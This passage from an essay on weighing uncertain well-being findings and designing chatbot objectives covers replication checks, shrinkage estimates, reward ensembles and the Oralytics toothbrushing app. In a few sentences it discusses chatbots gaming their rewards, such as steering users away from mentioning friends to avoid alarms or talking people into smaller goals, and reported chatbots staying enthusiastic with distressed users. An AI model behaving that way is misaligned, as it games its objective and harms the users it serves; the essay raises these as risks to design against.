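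Longer trials would help with some of this, but they make the problem of changing models worse. The British trial followed people for only two to three weeks, yet the version of GPT-4o it tested was already 18 months old when the results appeared. A three-year follow-up would give much better evidence about lasting well-being, but the chatbot would probably be obsolete before anyone could use the results.

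## Deciding how much weight a finding deserves

A designer who can't wait for a long trial has to judge a finding from existing studies. One way is to look for replications, shrink the published estimate, work out how much the effect may vary among new users, and compare the study with the product.

### Look for replications

A good place to start is the Replication Atlas, a search page from FORRT, the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training. A designer can search it by a study's title or author. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* explains that a study's record lists every replication recorded in the atlas, the outcome of each, and the passage that the outcome label comes from.

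FORRT's *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness* lists one replication of the 2008 experiment, a registered report from 2020, with the outcome "mixed". The label is fair, but it covers two tasks with different results. Buying something for a stranger made people happier, while remembering a past gift had no significant effect in one experiment and a small benefit in another. The record's text is more favourable than its label, concluding that spending on others does promote happiness but that the size of the effect depends on the method. A designer who read only "mixed" could easily drop the idea or build on remembering past gifts, the task with the weaker effect.

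The record also leaves out *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, the close replication with 133 people, even though its title includes the word "replication". New experiments on the same question are missing because the atlas includes a study only if its researchers set out to replicate a specific earlier one.

FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* lists 1,975 studies, or 45% of the total, with no replication on record. It counts 979 studies with successful replications, 770 with failed ones, 586 with mixed outcomes and 96 with replications but no recorded outcome. Some of the 1,975 are themselves replications, as FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s* shows. An empty record means only that FORRT has not indexed a replication attempt, so it should not count against a finding.

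These counts also don't show how often research replicates. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* describes the collection as neither representative nor comprehensive, because coverage depends on where its contributors have looked. It also reports no apparent link between the outcome of a replication and how often other researchers cite the original study afterwards, so a designer can't take frequent recent citations as a sign that a finding has replicated.

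The atlas doesn't list effect sizes, and its labels are based on how each replication team described its own result. FORRT advises people to treat the labels as a starting point and read the reports. A designer needs to find the effect size, the number of participants and the outcome measured in each report.

### Shrink the estimate

Shrinkage corrects a published estimate for the luck that probably helped to produce it. The designer begins with a prior, a description of how large effects of this kind usually are. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the corrected estimate is:

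$$\text{corrected estimate} = d \times \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + (\text{standard error})^2}$$

The prior variance is the square of the prior's standard deviation. When a study compares two groups of $n$ people, the standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/n}$.

Suppose a study of a new happiness exercise reports $d = 0.50$, and the designer thinks that the true effects of such exercises have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 people per group, the standard error is also 0.2:

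$$0.50 \times \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.04} = 0.25$$

In the small study, chance error is as large as the usual spread of true effects, so on average half of a high estimate comes from chance. With 1,000 people per group, the squared standard error is only 0.002 and the corrected estimate is 0.48. Even after correction, the true effect has a 95% chance of lying between about −0.03 and 0.53 for the small study, and between 0.39 and 0.56 for the large one.

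Shrinkage also deals with the problem of choosing the luckiest of many findings. In the earlier example, a designer picked the best of 20 markers, which had an estimated effect of 0.52 and a true effect of about 0.18. The true effects in that example averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. When a prior is centred on a value other than zero, the designer shrinks the distance from that value:

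$$0.10 + (0.52 - 0.10) \times \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.04} \approx 0.18$$

This is the right answer, and the designer did not need to know about the 19 other markers to reach it. But it depends on having the right prior.

If the designer found a replication in the first step, they have to decide whether to use the original study as well. Suppose the study with 50 people per group found an effect of 0.50, and a preregistered replication with 250 per group found 0.10. The corrected estimate is 0.08 from the replication alone, or 0.14 if the designer weights each study by its precision and then shrinks the result. Combining the studies uses more evidence, but using only the replication is safer if the original researchers might have tried several analyses and reported the best one.

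### Where a prior can come from

Medical researchers have the best data for building priors. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021) collected the main results of 23,551 randomized trials from the Cochrane database, a collection of medical reviews. They divided each estimate by its standard error to get a $z$-value, which equals the true effect divided by the standard error, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. They knew how much these errors vary, so they could remove that variation from the spread of the $z$-values and estimate how large the true effects were relative to their standard errors.

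The true effects were mostly small. Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that would matter to patients, but the median power to detect the effects the treatments really had was 13%. With power this low, significant results are often exaggerated. Estimates that were only just significant were typically about 1.7 times the true effect. Van Zwet and colleagues stress that the low power doesn't mean the researchers planned badly, since many treatments do less than people hope.

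Shrinkage can also make a disappointing result look better. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial compared two approaches to guiding treatment for patients in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The risk of death at any given moment was 25% lower under the experimental approach, but the result narrowly missed significance, and the investigators concluded that the approach did not reduce deaths. After shrinkage, the estimated reduction is about 16%, with a 91% chance that the approach helps. A designer who discards every non-significant finding will lose some good ideas. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) conclude that non-significant results often correspond to important effects.

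A follow-up, *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, used the database's grouping of trials into meta-analyses and again found that trials with statistically significant results considerably overestimated treatment effects.

Publication bias makes a prior built from published studies correct too little for exaggeration, because true effects look larger than they are when unsuccessful trials are missing from the database. Van Zwet and colleagues therefore expect the real exaggeration to be greater than they estimated, and think other fields may be worse.

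The formula assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Selective reporting within a study makes it more likely to be too high, so the estimate needs a larger correction. Suppose the researchers with 50 people per group measured four outcomes, each with the same true effect and independent errors, and published only the largest estimate. The corrected estimate then falls from 0.25 to about 0.20.

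SCORE gives a rough idea of how much stronger the correction should be in the behavioural sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the median effect fell from about $d = 0.5$ to 0.2, and the median original study had 206 participants. For a study of that size with two equal groups, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 would predict a fall to only 0.34. Predicting the fall to 0.2 would take a standard deviation of about 0.11. Some of the extra decline probably comes from selective reporting and some from changes of setting. A designer could reasonably use a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for an ordinary published psychology study and 0.2 for a preregistered one.

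### Are priors arbitrary?

Someone who dislikes an answer can always choose a prior that gives a different one, and some statisticians would rather use no prior at all. Gelman's (2023) post *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* instead calls it "kind of irresponsible" to ignore thousands of earlier trials. This is a good answer when earlier trials resemble the new study, but someone still has to decide which ones do.

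The practical test is to change the prior and see how much the corrected estimate changes. This table shows that estimate for a study that reports $d = 0.50$.

| Prior | 50 people per group | 200 per group | 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
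| Centred on 0.1, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Medical trials (van Zwet and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The objection holds for small studies. With 50 people per group, the answer ranges from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on which of the five priors is used, so the prior matters more than the data. With 1,000 per group, all five priors give nearly the same answer.

Leaving out the prior is no more neutral than using one. Accepting the estimate of 0.50 at face value is equivalent to using a prior with an infinite standard deviation, which treats an effect of 5 as no less plausible than an effect of 0.1. Nobody believes that a writing exercise could raise happiness by 5 standard deviations, which in men's heights would be a gap of about 35 centimetres.

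A designer also needs to know only whether the choice of prior changes the decision. Suppose a marker is worth using, despite the loss of politeness and accuracy, if its true effect is above 0.2. With 200 people per group, using the marker is the better choice under every prior in the table, so there is no need to settle which prior is right. With 50 per group, it is the better choice under every prior except the most sceptical. A study that small can't settle the decision, and running a larger test would be more useful than arguing about the prior.

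### Predict the effect on new users

Even a precise average may not apply to the people who will use a product. The gratitude megastudy found an average effect on life satisfaction of $d = 0.12$ across 34 countries. If the true effect in each country varies around this average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, then about 95% of countries should have effects within this range:

$$d \pm 1.96\,\tau$$

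Coles and colleagues found values of $\tau$ from about 0.10 to about 0.19, depending on the outcome. At 0.10, the range for life satisfaction is −0.08 to 0.32, and the exercises would make people slightly less satisfied in about one country in nine. At 0.19, the range is −0.25 to 0.49, and the effect would be negative in about a quarter of countries. For positive feelings, where the average was 0.37, nearly the whole range is above zero even at 0.19.

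This is how a finding can be true on average but false for a particular group of users. More participants from the same countries would make the average more certain but would hardly narrow the range, because the countries really do differ. Strictly, the range should also allow for error in the average, but in a study of 10,696 people that changes it very little.

If a designer knows where the users live, the results for that country are worth using, but they need shrinking too. The average country in the megastudy had about 315 participants. If two thirds of them did gratitude exercises, the standard error for one country was about 0.12. Suppose such a country showed no effect at all on life satisfaction. Shrinking that result towards the world average, with $\tau = 0.10$, gives:

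$$0.12 + (0 - 0.12) \times \frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.07$$

So the exercises may still do a little good there. A designer shouldn't read too much into the gap between Mexico, where they worked well, and Norway, where they hardly worked, because some of it will be due to chance.

Knowing why countries differ would help predict the effect in untested countries. Jones reports that the effect depended partly on how religious people are, how strict a country's social norms are, and how far people accept unequal power. But Coles and colleagues describe their estimates for these and other cultural differences as exploratory. They considered 12 differences with data from only 34 countries, so a designer should not yet use these estimates to decide who sees a gratitude exercise.

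Most findings come from one country, which calls for another correction. The original setting may have been unusually favourable, so a designer who wants to predict the effect elsewhere should add $\tau^2$ to the squared standard error before shrinking. For the study with 1,000 people per group and an estimate of 0.50, a $\tau$ of 0.10 gives:

$$0.50 \times \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.002 + 0.01} \approx 0.38$$

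The corrected estimate was 0.48 without $\tau$. The 95% range for a new country is about 0.11 to 0.66. For the study with 50 people per group, the corrected estimate falls only from 0.25 to 0.22, because chance was already the main source of error. Its range is −0.13 to 0.57. Recruiting more people in one place therefore helps less than it seems to, and the designer of a product for many countries learns more from a study spread across several of them.

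Estimating $\tau$ requires data from more than one country. For a single-country study of a brief well-being exercise, the megastudy's range of 0.10 to 0.19 is a reasonable guess, though the effects of exercises that depend more on local customs may vary more. The formula treats the new country as a random draw from places like those tested, so it understates the uncertainty if a product's users differ from everyone in the study in some important way, such as being in a mental health crisis.

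### Compare the study with the product

A chatbot or feed may differ from a study in other ways besides who its users are. Nudges are a useful example because researchers have measured how much smaller their effects are in practice. A nudge is a small change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler form, that leaves them free to choose as before. Many governments have set up teams, called nudge units, to design and test nudges.

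DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared all 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. The average nudge in the journals raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 33.4%. The average nudge in the nudge units raised it by 1.4 points, a relative increase of 8.0%. The nudges clearly still worked, and 1.4 points means 14,000 more people for every million who receive one, but someone who had planned around the journal results would have expected about six times as many.

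DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, explains about 70% of this gap, which means that much of the gap is not a loss from moving to a new setting. Differences in the nudges themselves, such as their topic and psychological mechanism, explain most of the remaining 30% or so.

A designer who has already shrunk an estimate shouldn't also cut it to a sixth, because that would correct for selective publication twice. Removing 70% of the 7.3-point gap lowers the journal average to about 3.6 points. The nudge units' 1.4 points is about 40% of that. This percentage is a rough guide to how much of an effect remains when a designer moves from the journal studies to a different feature with a different purpose. Taking 40% of the small study's corrected estimate of 0.22 gives about 0.09. A feature that closely copies a tested procedure should lose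 less, while one that borrows only the general idea could easily lose more.

That discount is crude, so it is worth checking how a particular study differs from the product. The comparison below is for a chatbot that suggests gratitude exercises.

| | Gratitude megastudy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People | Volunteers who had agreed to take part | Users who may have come for help with something else |
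| Delivery | In Brazil, prompts in an online tool | Prompts in a conversation |
| Frequency | One short exercise | Possibly one every day |
| Outcome | Answers straight after the exercise | Well-being weeks or months later |
| Alternative | Writing about past events, or only a questionnaire | Whatever the user would otherwise have done |

The chatbot's delivery of the exercise is fairly similar to the study's. A more serious difference is that chatbot users can ignore the suggestion. If one user in five does the exercise, and those users benefit as much as the volunteers did, the average effect on life satisfaction across all users is $0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.024$. The frequency could raise or lower the effect, since daily practice might build a habit or become a chore. The designer has to test which happens because it can't be calculated.

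For findings about spending on others, a designer can choose which experiment to start from by comparing the experiments with the planned product. The larger memory experiment, which found a small effect, is the starting point for a chatbot that reminds people of past generosity. For a shopping assistant that suggests a gift for someone in need, the starting point is the experiment in which students bought something for a stranger, though the assistant's users would presumably be spending their own money. A designer who changes a feed also has to consider how publishers will react, and studies of individual users can't show that.

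People who have run trials in similar products can help with these judgements. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the effects of the nudge units' trials. Most forecasters overestimated them, but practitioners with nudge experience were almost exactly right on average. They may have learned from seeing their own trials fail, since many failed trials never reach a journal. A technology company that keeps the results of all its past experiments, including the failures, could use them to build its own prior.

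## Designing an objective that tolerates a false finding

Even after shrinkage, an estimate can come from a false finding. A designer can prepare for this by building an objective that limits the harm from a mistake and reveals it early. The available designs have different drawbacks and catch different mistakes.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

A system can keep several possible rewards and act cautiously where they differ. In the first section's example, a user complains to a chatbot about a football match. The designer might think it equally likely that substantive replies help users, make no difference or annoy them, so the three possible rewards give substance a weight of 1, 0 and −0.5 respectively. Each score below is the reward model's score for the reply plus the weight times the reply's substance score. The first two replies keep their earlier scores, and the third, which jokes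 and then asks a question, gets 0.85 from the reward model and 0.6 for substance.

| Reply | If substance helps | If it makes no difference | If it annoys | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Question | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Joke, then question | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A system that assumes the finding is true picks the third reply, and so does one that maximizes the average. Averaging adds nothing by itself, because a single reward with the average weight of 1/6 gives the same scores. A system that maximizes the worst case just tells the joke. That choice is safe if the finding is false, but it gives up a reply that is slightly better on average.

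Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, inverse reward design, in 2017. Their robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. If the designer thought only of grass and dirt paths, the reward is no guide to lava, so the robot allows for the possibility that lava is terrible and goes around it. Similarly, a bonus for deep conversation, written with ordinary evenings in mind, is a poor guide to what to say to a user in crisis. The method works in small simulated worlds, but reasoning about every reward a designer might have meant is much harder for a chatbot.

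With language models, researchers turned to ensembles, in which several separately trained reward models score each reply. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues found that taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, greatly reduced over-optimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles help but don't eliminate the problem, because the models often make the same mistakes. A false finding is likely to be one of these shared mistakes. Five models trained with the same bonus for deep conversation will all favour it, and their agreement will be mistaken for confidence. The ensemble protects against a false finding only if some of its members leave it out or reverse it. Running five models also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

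Some later methods need only one model. In 2025 Yinglun Xu and colleagues trained a single pessimistic reward model, which gives a chatbot's new replies low scores unless the human comparisons support them. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose guarantee for correlated proxies appeared earlier, penalize the system for moving away from its starting behaviour. Neither requires the designer to know where the error is, but both offer little protection if the false finding favours replies the chatbot already gives often and raters like.

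### Limits and warning signals

A designer can also use a finding to set a limit. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are substantive. A bonus for substance could push this towards 100%, changing up to 800 of every 1,000 replies. A floor of 10% changes nothing while the chatbot stays above it. Even if the share would otherwise have fallen to zero, the floor affects only 100 replies in 1,000. The floor therefore does far less damage than the bonus if the finding is false, but also far less good if it is true, so limits suit findings that the designer half believes.

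A warning signal is weaker still, because it only prompts someone to look at the conversation or the chatbot to ask a question. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned sleep loss or growing distress while the chatbot kept the same enthusiastic tone. A developer could have the chatbot respond to such remarks by slowing down and questioning the premise of the conversation. This requires little psychological theory, since hardly anyone doubts that going days without sleep is a bad sign.

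Signals of rare problems produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 users are losing touch with their friends, and a signal detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 800 users correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so only about one alarm in seven is real. The response to an alarm should therefore be mild, such as asking how the user's week has been. The signal also has to stay out of training, because a chatbot that loses points for each alarm may learn to steer users away from mentioning their friends.

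### Oralytics

Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, shows how one team built an uncertain claim about people into a reward. The app connects to an electric toothbrush and uses reinforcement learning to decide, twice a day, whether to send a message. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), some messages tell users they have won a gift for themselves or a favourite charity. Others contain questions and answers, or feedback on earlier brushing.

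The uncertain claim is that too many messages wear people out, so that they stop responding. The learning algorithm would struggle to discover this for itself. It is a contextual bandit, a simple method that judges each action by its immediate reward, and it makes only 140 decisions per person over 70 days. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore put the claim into the reward:

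$$R = Q - C, \qquad Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

$B$ is the number of seconds the user brushes and $P$ is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend two minutes, and the limit of 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. $C$ is the cost of a message, and it is zero when the app sends nothing. Otherwise it depends on the user's average brushing score over roughly the past week, $\bar B$, and the recent share of decisions at which the app sent a message, $\bar A$:

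$$C = \xi_1\,[\bar B > 111 \text{ and } \bar A > 0.5] + \xi_2\,[\bar A > 0.8]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The first term protects people who already brush well, because the team expected them to lose patience sooner. The second term applies to everyone.

Trella and colleagues planned to set both weights, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, to 100. For a user who averages 120 seconds and has recently received messages at 60% of decisions, another message carries a 100-point penalty but can add only about 60 points to a typical session, because $Q$ can't exceed 180. The penalty therefore almost rules out messaging this user. A message can still be worth sending to someone who often skips brushing, even if the app has sent many, because getting that person to brush at all may add more than 100 points.

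To choose the weights, the team built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 real people. None of the 13 had ever received a message, so the team had to assume how strongly people would respond and how quickly they would tire of the messages. In the simulation, a user who received too many messages became less responsive, by a factor $E$. If the app then sent fewer messages, the user recovered after a week. If it didn't, the response shrank again. With $E = 0.5$, two reductions in a row left a quarter of the original response.

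The team tried three values of $E$: 0.8 for mild fatigue, 0.5 for moderate fatigue, and 0 for users who stopped responding. For each value it tested a grid of weights, running 100 simulated trials of 72 users for every combination. It compared the weights on both the average and the 25th percentile of users' total brushing scores, so that gains for good brushers could not hide losses among poor ones.

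Using no penalty gave the worst result in every case. Stronger assumed fatigue favoured larger penalty weights. For the poorer brushers, the best value of $\xi_1$ was zero, because they rarely brushed well enough for that term to apply. Trella and colleagues chose intermediate weights that did reasonably well across the three simulated worlds, although other weights did better in particular ones.

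This is a sensible way to choose a number when nobody knows the true one. But the simulated users tired under the same conditions that triggered the penalty, which were receiving more than 50% of messages for good brushers and more than 80% for everyone else, so the simulation favoured a penalty of that form. The team also didn't simulate users who never tire ($E = 1$). Simulated messages never made brushing worse in the moment, so for those users the penalty could only have held back useful messages. The results show how large the penalty should be if people tire in roughly the assumed way, but they aren't evidence that people do.

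Some evidence for fatigue comes from a different toothbrushing trial, in secondary schools. *Process Evaluation of a Secondary School‐Based Digital Behaviour Change Intervention* reports that pupils generally found text reminders helpful, but that some found them annoyingly frequent and repetitive and muted or blocked them. This supports the general claim that people tire of reminders more than it supports the details of the simulation, because a pupil who has blocked the messages, unlike the simulated users, won't become responsive again after a quiet week.

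### What the Oralytics trials found

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed the 72 patients whose data the system had saved correctly. They examined what the algorithm had learned and left the main question, whether the messages improved brushing, to a separate analysis. That analysis uses brushing quality without the penalty. Leaving out the penalty matters because, when it applies, sending fewer messages can raise the reward even if nobody brushes better.

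The algorithm seemed to learn when messages help. To check whether this was chance, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, setting the effect of messages in that situation to zero. In the evening, messages appeared to help people who had brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. In the morning, they appeared not to help people who were brushing fairly well, had received several messages and had opened the app. In a third situation, a promising upward trend looked just like the simulated trials in which messages had no effect, so it was probably chance, but the team might have taken it for a discovery without the simulations.

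The trial could reveal little about fatigue because heavy messaging was rare. Participants had recently received messages at more than 45% of decisions only about a quarter of the time, and their recent brushing averaged more than 100 seconds about as often. If the planned thresholds of 50% and 111 seconds still applied and the two conditions were unrelated, the first penalty could have applied less than one time in 16.

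The app timed its messages by the brushing times that participants reported at the start, and this more ordinary assumption caused more trouble. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had brushed before the message arrived on 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days when they both received a message and brushed. Even a well-tuned fatigue penalty could not have fixed the timing.

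In the second trial, the app no longer learns whether to send a message. It sends one with a fixed probability of 50% at each opportunity, about one a day, and learns only the best time to send it. This in effect replaces the fatigue penalty with a fixed limit, so the system depends less on any theory of fatigue but can't send fewer messages to a particular user who has tired of them. Among the first 20 participants to finish, the app scheduled a message time in the three hours before 58.8% of brushing sessions. The figure would have been 48.8% if the app had used the times people reported.

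Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush and the app, but only one group gets coaching. Another copy, from Veeva, gives the main outcome as the change over 19 weeks in how often and how long people brush. The trial should therefore show whether the coaching as a whole works, but it can't show whether one message a day is too many.

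The team also prepared for failures of the system itself. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for an unreasonably high or low number of messages, which staff treated as the most serious kind of alarm. The algorithm never triggered one, but it crashed twice during the first trial, and the app then followed a schedule it had saved earlier. A chatbot's developer could likewise decide in advance which simpler objective to return to if a finding fails to replicate.

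### Evaluating first and training later

Anderson and colleagues would use follow-up answers for evaluation before anyone trains on them, and a developer can apply the same rule to a behavioural marker. At first, the developer only records the marker. Next, the developer instructs the chatbot to show more of the behaviour to a random half of users and asks all users weeks later how they are doing. The developer adds the marker to the reward only if that half does better, and then with a small weight and a limit. The developer keeps another measure of well-being out of training throughout, to be able to notice if it and the marker diverge.

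This takes time and needs users who will answer questions. It can also fail without anyone noticing if developers use the marker to choose between models, because picking the highest-scoring of five similar versions raises the marker score by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. A test of slightly deeper conversation can't show what happens once training has made every conversation deep.

The strictness of the test should depend on what could go wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that the evidence required for a safety claim should increase with how severe and irreversible a failure would be. By this rule, a marker that makes a chatbot tell fewer jokes needs less testing than one that changes how it responds to someone in despair. The safeguards need testing too. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited independent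 verification of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but the result is a reason not to assume that a published safeguard will work in a new product.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a feature adds 0.10 standard deviations to each user's well-being if the finding behind it is true, and costs 0.05 if it is false. If both are equally likely, launching the feature now is worth:

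$$0.5 \times 0.10 - 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$$

After a decisive test, the designer launches the feature only if the finding is true, so the expected benefit is $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$. The test doubles the expected benefit because it prevents a harmful launch when the finding is false.

Delay reduces this advantage. If the feature would be in use for 24 months, launching now gives a total benefit of $24 \times 0.025 = 0.60$, measured in standard deviations times months. Testing for three months first gives $21 \times 0.05 = 1.05$. Testing first is better if the test takes less than 12 months. The table shows how this result changes with the designer's confidence.

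| Probability that the finding is true | Launch now | Launch after a decisive test | Longest test worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.02 | 0.02 | Almost 24 months |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.05 | 12 months |
| 70% | 0.055 | 0.07 | About 5 months |
| 90% | 0.085 | 0.09 | About 6 weeks |

Real tests are not decisive. If a test approves 80% of the features that help and 5% of those that harm, launching after the test is worth about 0.039 a month, or 0.81 over 21 months. That is still better than launching now. A randomized test also recovers part of the value lost to the delay, because half the users get the feature while the test runs.

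The cost of the test matters mainly for products with few users. The decisive three-month test gains each user the equivalent of 0.45 standard deviations of well-being sustained for a month. If the test costs \$90,000 and the product has 1,000 users, the company pays \$200 for each standard deviation sustained for a month. With a million users, it pays 20 cents. A company with a large audience therefore has little reason to skip the test, unless the model will be obsolete before the results arrive.

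### Letting users state the goal

A designer can rely less on any general theory of well-being by asking users what they want. If someone tells a chatbot that she wants to see her friends more often, it can ask each week whether she did, and nobody has to prove that seeing friends makes people happier. The chatbot still relies on psychology when it chooses how to help, for example by suggesting reminders. But if reminders don't work, it can learn within weeks that she isn't seeing her friends more often.

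The main drawback is that the developer can no longer easily compare users. Someone who plans one phone call and makes it has reached 100% of her goal, while someone who plans five and makes three has reached 60%. A chatbot rewarded for the percentage could learn to talk people into smaller plans. Goals also go out of date, and some are dangerous, such as weight loss for a person with an eating disorder. So a system that follows stated goals still needs limits that the user did not choose.

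People can also be wrong about their own habits, as the reported brushing times showed. A reasonable approach is to let users decide what the system is for and use data to correct its factual assumptions.

### Is waiting any safer?

One objection to this caution is that a chatbot always has some objective. While a designer waits for better evidence about well-being, the chatbot keeps learning from approval or engagement, and nobody has shown that those are good for people either. Anderson and colleagues add that usage-based pricing and retention targets favor this default by rewarding companies for keeping people talking.

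The objection is right that the default deserves the same scrutiny, at least for personal advice. For tasks such as coding, approval has better support, because users can often see at once whether an answer works. The objection can also change the result of the calculation above, because the gains and losses there are relative to the default. If the default is 0.04 worse than the designer thought, the feature adds 0.14 when the finding is true and subtracts only 0.01 when it is false. Over 24 months, launching now is then worth 1.56, compared with 1.47 for launching after a three-month test.

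So a bad enough default can justify acting on an uncertain finding. But the designer needs evidence of how bad the default is, and simpler remedies may be available. A developer can remove a reward for thumbs-up ratings or limit unjustified agreement without settling what a good life is. Launching to a random half of users also avoids most of the dilemma, because many people get the feature early and the developer still learns whether it works.

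Another objection is that well-being goals are paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues favour such goals but warn that a system could contain hidden values, push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They distinguish guidance users have consented to from goals others set for them, and they accept that some people will want a system that just follows instructions.

The objection is strong against a hidden objective applied to everyone, and a false finding makes it stronger, because users then lose some control and get nothing in return. It is much weaker against a mode that people choose, understand and can overrule. An engagement objective isn't neutral either, since a company chose it and few users agreed to it. But people who choose to be challenged may respond to it better than others would, so good results among them are a poor reason to make a voluntary mode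 standard.

Follow-up data create a privacy risk because answers about loneliness or regret are sensitive, especially when a company stores them beside the conversations. But a developer doesn't need answers from everyone. Detecting an effect of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 1,570 people in each of two groups, even if the product has millions of users. For the basic comparison, the developer needs only each person's group and score.

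The developer could also have each phone add random noise to the score before sending it. If the noise varies as much as the answers do, any single score reveals much less about the person, and the test needs about 6,300 people instead of 3,100. A large company could easily include that many. It is harder to protect privacy when finding out why a feature failed, because someone has to read conversations. The developer can limit this to a smaller group who have agreed to it, though they may not be the people the feature harmed.
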